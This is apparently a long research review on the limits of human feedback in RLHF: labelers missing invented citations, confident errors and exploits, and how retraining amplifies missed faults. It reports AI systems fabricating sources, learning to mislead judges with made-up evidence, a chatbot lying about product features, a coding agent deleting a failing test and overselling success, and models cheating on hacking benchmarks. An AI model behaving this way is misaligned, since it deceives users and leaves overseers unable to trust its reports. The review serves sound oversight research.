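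### One claim, three checks

Suppose a manager asks whether experienced programmers are better at reviewing AI-written code, and the policy replies that experience makes no difference. Here are three bad citations it could offer.

The first is "Kaufman and Murali (2026), *Experience and the Review of AI-Written Code*". The researchers are real and published on a related subject that year, but the title is invented. A labeler who recognises the names may not search for the title, though a search takes about a minute and finds nothing.

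The second is Kaufman and Murali's real paper on AI-written assertions, which the policy wrongly describes as a test of people reviewing complete programs. This time a search finds the paper, but the labeler has to open it to learn that participants judged single assertions.

In the third case, the policy correctly reports the paper's finding that experience didn't predict how well people judged assertions. It then advises the manager not to bother assigning experienced reviewers. A labeler who finds and reads the paper will confirm the citation. But the answer omits the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners. That experiment was small, so a fair answer would say the evidence conflicts. To penalize the omission, a labeler must already know about that experiment or spend an hour or more looking for it.

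If labelers check only whether a cited paper exists, the reward model would learn to penalise invented titles but would still give full reward for real papers that don't support the claim. The policy may then switch from inventing papers to citing real ones that don't support its claims.

### How often models invent sources

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. The models invented a paper in 55% of responses. The rate ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for the small model Ministral 3B, and was 35% across the five models released in 2026.

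Claude Opus 4.8 did well partly because it declined to answer 52% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21% of its references. Declining is the right behavior for a model that can't look anything up, but a labeler who doesn't search for the references may prefer a competing answer that cites a neat but false one.

A quick look at a real reference can mislead too. When models named a real paper with a working identifier, they listed the authors correctly only 52% of the time, usually getting the first author right and inventing the others. Topaz and colleagues didn't test whether the papers supported the passages, so these figures cover only the easiest of the three checks.

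Web search reduces fabrication but doesn't end it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that systems with search invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that measured hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

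Even when only a small share of citations are false, a long document has a good chance of containing one. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting requests to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 had a hallucination rate of 6.57%. If each citation independently has that chance of being false, a document with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one false citation. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

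### How many get past readers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. A real reference can fail to match because of a typo or an obscure source, so they used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated that about 147,000 invented references appeared in papers across four large collections in 2025.

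They also found that moderators at arXiv, a site for papers that haven't been peer reviewed, let through about 79% of the nonexistent references in submitted papers. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists. The team then compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85% of the nonexistent references in the preprints were still there after review and editing.

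So authors, reviewers and editors together removed only about 15%. If labelers noticed invented references at that rate, which is well below the 27% break-even point in the earlier example, the reward model would learn to favor answers that contain them. But a peer reviewer reads a long article mainly for its methods and results, while a labeler may have only three references to check.

Some of the errors that reviewers missed were visible without a search. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 fabricated citations that the detection company GPTZero had found in 53 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. One citation listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and included a note that the web address would be added later. Another had a working link to a paper with a different title and authors.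 A reader who clicked it and saw a real paper could easily have taken the citation as confirmed.

Ansari's sample contains only citations that got past reviewers, so it doesn't give a detection rate. But the "Firstname Lastname" entry suggests that reviewers weren't reading the reference list closely. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed 30 reviewers, of whom about 77% said they didn't check references thoroughly and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one.

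Checking every reference properly takes a long time. An automated search by Xu and colleagues flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references as doubtful, and 16 people took about a month to check them by hand. If they worked full time, that is roughly an hour per reference, including a second check by another person. Only 739 of the flagged references (29%) were invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) also found that most suspicious references in computing education papers were valid variants or ordinary errors. A labeler who rejects every source they can't find immediately will often penalize correct citations.

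People have more reason to check citations in court, because a lawyer can win by showing that the other side's precedent doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks such cases, had listed about 712 decisions by late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, the list had grown to 2,184, according to Vaquill. The list includes only cases that someone caught, so it doesn't show how many fabrications went unnoticed.

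Judges can miss false citations too. On October 22, 2026, a US appeals court threw out a federal judge's order blocking a Mississippi law and moved the case to another judge. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the first judge's orders had contained invented quotations and cited a nonexistent case. People without lawyers are even less able to catch them because, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

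### Access and effort

Liu and colleagues showed how much access matters by planting false citations in excerpts from legal briefs and asking an AI agent to find them. The agent used GPT-5 and could search legal databases and the web.

| False citation | What reveals it | Share the agent caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A search | 100% |
| The reference leads to a different case | A search | 97.1% |
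| The case doesn't support the claim | Reading the opinion | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | Comparing it with the opinion | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2% |

A wrong page number is a simple error, but free databases often omit the official page numbers, and asking the same agent ten times wouldn't supply them.

Reviewers who can check the sources may still not do so. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measured this with AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up the companies' financial statements one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of work and a missed error as 10 hours.

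In the main comparison, the model reviewed the same 40 briefs under three sets of instructions. Twelve of the briefs contained an error.

| What the instructions said about the error rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, which was true | 12 | 0 |
| 3% | 3 | 9 |
| 3%, with a warning to treat such claims as unverified | 5 | 7 |

All 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, and the 16 misses all came from reviews that never looked at such a line. The warning had little effect. In 26 of the 40 reviews that included it, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then looked up nothing.

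This evidence covers only one model and planted errors, which were easy to recognise once the right number was on the screen. An invented title is also easy to recognise, because a failed search is hard to overlook. Misused sources are harder to catch, since a reader can open the right paper and still misunderstand it. For invented sources, a developer would probably gain more by requiring labelers to record the result of each search than by telling them to be careful.

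### Why assured answers win approval

A wrong argument can win approval without a false citation. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A user tests positive and asks what that means. The policy's answer is that the test is wrong for only 5% of healthy people, so the user is 95% likely to have the disease. It then gives clear advice on what to do next.

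The true chance that a person with a positive result has the disease is about 15%. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 also test positive. The chance is therefore 90 / (90 + 495).

A labeler can tell in seconds that the reply is fluent, but finding the error takes a calculation that many people don't know how to do. The reply also sounds confident, and in everyday life people who sound confident often do know more. The error is harder still to notice because all the advice follows from the 95% figure, so the reply doesn't contradict itself. A competing reply that says "it depends how common the disease is" is closer to the truth but may look evasive.

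*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of tone by giving models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

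A separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, and their ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68). This doesn't prove that tone caused the high ratings, because better answers may also sound more assured. In another part of the study, a factual error lowered an answer's rating much less than a refusal did.

Hosking and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers. People preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, although 52% of those answers contained errors. Kabir's team attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

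The models in both studies are long out of date, but newer work has similar findings. In Kaufman and Murali's study, even incomplete explanations made programmers more confident. Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty that made a policy more confident but less accurate.

Sometimes a labeler has no right answer to choose. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had people re-examine comparisons from Anthropic's early public dataset and let them say that both answers were bad. In 36% of the pairs judged this way, both answers contained misinformation or were irrelevant. The original labelers had to pick a winner anyway, so their labels recorded only which bad answer they preferred. A "both wrong" option would at least let a developer set such pairs aside.

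### What more labels can't supply

The disease question has a known answer, 15%. A labeler who has that figure can reject the wrong reply in seconds, and so could a program. Without it, majority voting can make the labels less accurate, as it did with the unnoticed exploit earlier. If each labeler has a 40% chance of choosing the right reply, a majority of 101 independent labelers will be right only about 2% of the time.

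Other questions have no answer key, but an expert can settle them. For example, whether a contract clause protects a client may depend on a definition 40 pages earlier and on how courts have read similar wording. A lawyer with the contract and enough time can judge the answer, but even a hundred people without legal training can say only which answer sounds more like a lawyer's.

For some questions, nobody knows the answer yet. Suppose two policies predict opposite results for a drug trial that hasn't begun. Experts can reject a prediction that contradicts established chemistry, but if both predictions are plausible, the experts' labels record which argument persuaded them. Using those labels as the reward teaches the policy to persuade experts. Until the trial produces a result, a developer can reward only the parts of each argument that someone can check now, such as the calculations and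 the description of earlier trials. Formal mathematics is an exception, because a program can check every step of a proof, even if nobody has proved the result before.

### What an expert's judgement costs

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience to judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause or preparing questions for a client interview. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons between two answers and scored 1,539 answers against written criteria.

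The 3,069 judgements took about 242 hours, an average of just under five minutes each. The researchers valued the time of lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and everyone else's at $125, for an estimated total of $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement. A judgement of average length would cost about $10 at the lower rate and $79 at the higher one. The actual bill was smaller than the estimate because some lawyers worked for free.

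Yang and colleagues tested the lawyers' judgment by having Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the answer intended to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Scoring against the written criteria ranked that answer higher only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half, and took more than twice as long.

Because each lawyer did better than chance, combining their judgements helped. If 11 lawyers each had a 66.9% chance of being right and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 88% of the time, at a cost of roughly $174. In the study, the ranking based on all the lawyers' comparisons on a task had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order.

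Some of their mistakes may not be independent, though. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers collected 300 more comparisons after reversing which answer was longer. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without it, the success rate would be about 56%. The estimate assumes that extra length helps a good answer as much as brevity hurts it. Length may also reflect real quality in legal work, where a careful answer covers more exceptions.

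The $16 figure is also the price of an opinion rather than a full check, since the typical comparison took under two minutes, too little time to read the cases an answer cites. The study measured whether lawyers could recognise better work overall, not how often they would catch one false precedent in a well-written memo.

### What it takes to reveal each exploit

"Ordinary fresh labels" in this table means quick comparisons by labelers who read both answers but don't search, run tests or consult an expert. The times for silent bugs and agent sessions, and the price of a lawyer's judgement, come from the studies above and in the previous section. The other times and prices are rough estimates.

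| Exploit | What reveals it | Rough cost | Do ordinary fresh labels suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding or jargon that only the reward model likes | Comparing answers that differ in the habit | A minute or two | Usually |
| Padding or lists that labelers like | Instructions that say when the habit is useful | A minute or two, plus writing the instructions | No |
| Needless refusals | Asking which reply is more helpful | Under a minute | Yes, if labelers judge helpfulness |
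| Flattery | A judge who isn't its target, with instructions to look for it | A few minutes | No, and they may reinforce it |
| Verbal tics | Counting phrases across model versions | A short program and stored outputs | No |
| False claims about unseen actions | A complete record of what the policy did | Minutes to hours | No |
| Silent bugs in short programs | A test of the requirement that the code breaks | About 5 to 10 minutes | No |
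| Exploits in long agent sessions | Reviewing the session, sometimes with outside information | Under 5 minutes to over an hour | Only for the obvious ones |
| Invented sources | Searching for the title and checking the details | A minute or two, up to an hour for obscure sources | No |
| Real sources that don't support the claim | Reading the source | 10 minutes to an hour | No |
| Selective use of evidence | Knowing the other research | An expert's time, or hours of searching | No |
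| Confident errors on questions with an answer key | The key | Seconds, once the key exists | No |
| Confident errors that only an expert can settle | An expert with the documents and enough time | $10 to $79 for a five-minute legal opinion, more for a full check | No |
| Persuasive answers to open questions | A future result or a formal proof | Unknown, possibly years | No |

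## What happens when the reward model is retrained on labels that miss the exploit?

Fresh labels correct only the exploits that labelers notice. Labelers mark these down, the retrained reward model penalizes them, and the policy stops producing them. The reward model still rewards the exploits that labelers miss, which make up a larger share of the policy's answers as the others disappear. The next batch of answers to be labeled therefore contains more of them, and labelers approve most of them again.

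### Two rounds of the loop

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a policy answers research questions, and each answer is sound, padded, or built on a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Labelers always notice padding and choose a padded answer over a sound one in only 15% of comparisons. They notice a misused paper 15% of the time, which is below the break-even rate, so they choose that answer over a sound one in about 57% of comparisons.

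The first reward model, trained on old labels, overrates padding. It gives padded answers a bonus of 0.5 points and answers that misuse papers a bonus of 0.27. The developer trains the policy with β at 0.25, then collects fresh labels. The new reward model predicts the labelers' judgments perfectly, so it takes 1.73 points off for padding and leaves the bonus for misusing papers at 0.27. The second round of training continues from the first round's policy.

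| Share of answers | Starting policy | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 28% | 45% |
| Padded | 20% | 60% | Under 1% |
| Misused paper | 10% | 12% | 55% |
| Any fault | 30% | 72% | 55% |
| A fault that labelers notice | 22% | 62% | 8% |

The policy is now almost twice as likely to give a faulty answer as the one the developer started with, although it looks much better when judged only by the faults that labelers notice.

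Retraining on the next batch of labels will reinforce the reward model's mistake. After round one, about 7% of random pairs compare an answer that misuses a paper with a sound answer. After round two, 49% do, so the next reward model will estimate the undeserved bonus more precisely. A third round of training raises the share of answers that misuse a paper to 78%.

Restarting from the original model each time works well when the labels are right. When the labels miss the exploit, restarting slows this loop but doesn't reverse it. With the same rewards, 30% of the answers would misuse papers after round two, and that share would then stay the same.

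The labelers' detection rate can also fall without the labelers getting any worse. Suppose half of the misused papers are clumsy choices, such as a medical trial cited in an answer about software, and labelers notice 60% of those but only 10% of the plausible ones. The average detection rate is 35%, well above break-even. But a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds will penalize the clumsy ones and reward the plausible ones. After one round of training at the same β, more than 98% of the misused papers are plausible, and the detection rate is about 11%.

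As an exploit spreads, it becomes easier to find for anyone who checks properly. A person who read the papers behind 20 answers would expect to find two or three misused papers after round one and 11 after round two.

Related loops can arise even when every label is right. Gauthier and colleagues call theirs "alignment collapse" and attribute it to training that ignores how the policy's answers will change the next reward model. The loop that Hahm and colleagues produced came from an irrelevant habit that accompanied good answers. A different training method or better-chosen pairs could help in those cases, but when labelers miss the exploit, the labels themselves favor the wrong answers.

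### How training made wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues measured how much worse people become at judging a policy after it has trained on an imperfect reward. They used a reading task and a programming task, both with known right answers.

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages about 5,000 tokens long. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most popular wrong one, and the policy had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The programming problems came from APPS, where each problem has an average of 34 tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

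The team trained policies on three rewards. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check code. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a person's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests.

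People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which, on 250 questions per task. The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question. They could look at the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read all of it. The 10 programmers, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

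Training barely changed how often the policies were right, but it changed the verdicts a great deal.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

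In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than random guessing. The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, though the paper's summary writes these increases as percentages. In relative terms, people approved about 60% more of the wrong answers in both cases.

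The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Nine of the ten made more mistakes on these programs, although with so few people the increase was only just statistically significant.

### What the policies learned

In the reading task, both the starting policies and the trained ones invented evidence, but the trained ones did so more convincingly. One trained policy defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the reader cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The starting policies also contradicted themselves more, for example by defending answer A and then choosing B. The trained policies argued consistently for the wrong answer, and their reasoning errors were harder to spot.

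In programming, the starting policy's wrong programs usually failed the first test a labeler wrote, while the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the labeler's tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the labeler tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The labeler rejected the starting policy's program for the same problem, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

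The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so labelers had to rely on their own tests. Labelers often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, but the trained policy wrote less code of that kind. As in the invented example, it made fewer of the errors that people knew how to find.

Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activations. The detector was nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the policy trained with the two easy tests.

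The team then trained policies on the true reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. These policies gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose far less. In the reading task, the true reward depended only on the choice of answer, not the argument for it, so the arguments were often unconvincing and many readers said they were unsure. In programming, people became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. This comparison suggests that the imperfect rewards made the earlier policies misleading, since reinforcement learning on the true reward had much less of that effect.

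The experiment covers only one round of training, and nobody retrained a reward model on the new verdicts, so it doesn't show that the loop continues. But the next round of labels would look like those verdicts, which in the reading task approved 65–70% of the wrong answers on questions the policy failed both times.

### A reward model that never saw the story

The reading result depends on details that the paper doesn't mention. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) went through the code and found that the reward model scored arguments about a story without ever receiving the story, so it could learn which arguments sounded right but could not check them against the text.

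The policy was also missing information because the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the short and full versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the short ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. So the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it anyway. When the team reran the original code, the trained policies picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

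Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model under more realistic conditions. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and revised the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered. To separate the effects of these changes, they also ran a version with the new model and prompts but with the same information missing as before.

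| Set-up | Accuracy | Did the trained reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompts and missing information | About 52% before training, 50% after | Yes |
| New model and prompts, information still missing | Close to chance after training | No |
| New model and prompts, full stories | 49% before training, 72% after | No |

With the full stories, training taught the policy to answer correctly. Restoring the stories accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but in the middle row, the new model and prompts had already eliminated the fall in accuracy. The comparison therefore doesn't support Chandna and colleagues' claim that the original reward hacking was entirely due to the missing information. They didn't test the new model and the new prompts separately, because each run took eight high-end chips for about three days.

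They also reran only one of the three set-ups and did no new human study, so their result doesn't show how often people would approve wrong answers from the corrected policy. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that the paper presents its set-up as standard practice and probably overstates the size of the effect.

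Wen's team replied that flawed supervision was the point of the experiment. A person with three minutes can't check a long article, so a reward model that doesn't see the article imitates a hurried judge. They argued that open training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They added that nobody had told the policy to deceive or rewarded deception directly. The policy had trained on a reward model, not on the judgments of the people it misled.

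The reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the policy. But even a hurried reader can look up a quotation in the passage, which the reward model could not do, and human judges' hurry is no reason to hide most of the story from the policy. The human measurements are still valid, because people did approve more of the wrong answers that these policies wrote. For the reading task, though, the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so the measurements don't show how much a well-informed policy would mislead people after ordinary RLHF.

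### What the judge can check shapes what training teaches

The two teams disagree about what counts as realistic, but their results are compatible. The policies learned to persuade when the reward couldn't depend on whether an answer was right. Accuracy rose when the reward could depend on this because it came from the answer key or from a reward model that had access to the full story. Two other experiments varied the judge's information more directly.

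*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. Each customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. For each of three products, the chatbot could see features that the customer couldn't. A larger AI model played the customer and supplied the labels. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

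When the judge rated each conversation as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' average score fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Satisfaction and the average score both rose when the judge learned how the purchase had turned out before giving its rating.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a policy to solve mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. When the judge saw only the policy's solution, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. In other runs, the judge also read objections from a critic, the same policy in a second role. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7% instead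 of 72.6%. A policy trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

The judge was the same model with and without the critic, so the improvement came from what it was shown. The runs with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate, which may explain part of the delay before problems appeared. The critic's objections could also become an exploit. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every case by writing at length, because the judge favored long text.

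### Correcting the examples instead of the policy

A developer who can't improve the judge can still change how its comparisons are used. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) compared two uses. In both, the policy first learned to imitate example answers, many of which were wrong.

In most of the experiments, a small AI model stood in for the unreliable human. One version wrote the example answers, and another chose between pairs of answers. A larger model then learned from both. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions safely. After imitating the examples, the larger model was more accurate than the small model that had written them, but much less accurate than if it had learned from correct examples.

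Preference training then did little or nothing to correct the errors the policy had copied, and in some cases accuracy fell. Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In each round, the current policy wrote two new answers to every prompt, the unreliable judge picked one, and the policy trained on these fresh labels.

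When Ye and colleagues supplied perfect comparisons, a small β, which lets the policy move further, worked best because the policy had to change a lot to lose its copied errors. With unreliable comparisons, a small β led to overoptimization. Only a large β gave any improvement, but it also preserved most of the copied errors.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to edit the example answers. Each round has four steps:

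1. Divide the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it didn't see.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing example, and replace the example if the judge prefers the new answer. In the main experiments, at most 15% of the examples could change per round.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the whole edited set.

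The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes it memorized from its training examples. Its answers to prompts it hasn't seen are more likely to improve on the existing answers.

An unreliable judge can still improve the set of examples. Suppose the existing example is right and the new answer wrong for 100 prompts, and the reverse is true for another 100. A judge who picks the right one 60% of the time will replace 60 wrong examples with right ones and 40 right examples with wrong ones, for a net gain of 20. The new model can differ greatly from the old one because training starts again from the edited examples, with no penalty to keep the model close to the previous policy.

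Label refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. The examples became more accurate with each round, and with perfect comparisons they approached or passed the accuracy of a model trained on correct examples. With unreliable comparisons the gains were modest, usually a few percentage points. Replacing examples without using the judge's comparisons made the results worse, so even unreliable comparisons carried useful information.

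Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain the machine learning method "random forest", described an unmapped forest. Another worker later replaced that example with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, refinement improved the model quickly and steadily. DPO improved it slowly with a large β, or quickly at first and then hardly at all with a small one. Only one DPO setting had fresh labels in both rounds, because the others reused the comparisons collected for it.

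The workers wrote poor examples but seem to have compared answers fairly well, since the results looked most like the simulations with bad examples and reliable comparisons. People can also do this task when they have time, so the study tested errors made in haste more than errors people can't see. It also used DPO, so a pipeline with a separate reward model might behave differently.

A blind spot would damage the edited examples too, though probably more slowly. Suppose the judge prefers the wrong answer 60% of the time on those 200 prompts. One round of refinement would reduce the number of right examples from 100 to 80. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the same preference gives the wrong answer a reward 0.41 points higher, and training with β at 0.1 would cut a policy's rate of right answers from 50% to 2%. But the models in the next round of refinement would learn from the damaged examples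 and propose more wrong answers of the same kind, and the judge would keep preferring them.

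## How does the boundary move as models and checking tools improve?

Better models make fewer errors, so labelers have fewer to miss. But the errors that remain are often ones that earlier labels and tests missed, and as models take on bigger jobs, labelers have to find those errors in longer pieces of work. Checking tools also improve. AI reviewers can read far more than people can, and for a few kinds of task a program can replace reading altogether. Some of these changes make exploits easier to correct and others make them harder, and the net effect differs from one exploit to the next.

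### Fewer errors leave fewer corrections

In an invented example, an older policy gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and labelers catch 40% of those errors. A better policy gets 20 wrong, but its errors are subtler and labelers catch 25% of them. In both batches, labelers also reject 2% of the right answers.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Older policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 20 |
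| Wrong answers that labelers catch | 80 | 5 |
| Wrong answers that labelers miss | 120 | 15 |
| Right answers that labelers reject | 16 | 20 |

The better policy does much less harm, since only 15 wrong answers get through instead of 120. But the reward model learns less from labels on the better policy's answers. The developer would have to label 16,000 of them to get 80 corrections again. Mistaken rejections are also a bigger problem, making up four in five rejections, compared with one in six for the older policy.

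The lower detection rate can reverse what the reward model learns. In the earlier example, labelers had to notice an exploit at least 27% of the time to keep the exploiting answer from winning more than half of comparisons. With the same win rates, that answer wins 43% of comparisons when labelers notice 40% of exploits and 51% when they notice 25%. The reward model goes from penalizing the exploit to giving it a small bonus, even though the policy makes a tenth as many errors.

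Rarity by itself can lower the detection rate. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who almost never find anything give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they say something is there.

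In a follow-up, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies that failed and one that worked, a short burst of practice in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. A developer could do something similar by mixing known errors into the labelers' queue, which would also measure how often they catch errors. Reading an argument is different from scanning a picture, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment also missed most errors once it was told that errors were rare.

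Longer jobs make the labeler's task harder. If a model makes an error in 1% of its steps, a 20-step job has an 18% chance of containing at least one. Suppose a newer model cuts the rate to 0.2% but takes on 200-step jobs. The chance of an error rises to 33%, and the labeler has to find it among ten times as many steps.

Serious exploits are already rare in some ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a research organization. About 2% contained severe overselling of success, and about 2% contained severe evasion of oversight. In one session, the agent deleted an integration test that it couldn't get to pass, then announced that it had converted the project's integration tests. Someone reading sessions at random would find severe overselling in about one in 50, and people searching pictures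 already begin to miss things that rare.

A low reported rate of cheating can also mean that nobody looked closely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) studied Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that a model solves by finding a secret string. One earlier audit had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis individually audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models and found that, under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The earlier audits covered other models and conditions, so closer reading may not explain the whole difference.

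Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. Such probing is probably harder to recognize as cheating, because solving a hacking puzzle also involves probing computer systems.

### What AI help does to a labeler's judgement

A model could help people find errors they can't find alone. OpenAI's code critic, CriticGPT (McAleese et al., 2024), was an early success. Contractors who used it wrote more thorough reviews than contractors who worked alone. But contractors using CriticGPT caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. They helped mainly by rejecting some of its false bug reports.

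*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a much wider range of work. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Raters had to spot dangerous steps in a robot's plan, decide whether a model was lying, find sabotage in an agent's session, check facts, or choose the better of two replies in an emotional conversation, among other tasks. The study kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so its results describe cases that are hard for AI as well as for people. This rule excluded one dataset of reward hacks, on which the model scored 96%.

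Three raters judged each item, and the most common answer counted. Some raters worked unaided. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. A third group worked with Google's Gemini, which split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the others to the rater.

| Accuracy of the raters | Unaided | With Sonnet's candidate answers | With Gemini's subtasks |
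|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Raters did 7.3 points better with Sonnet and 11.5 points better with Gemini on items the model got right, but much worse on items it got wrong.

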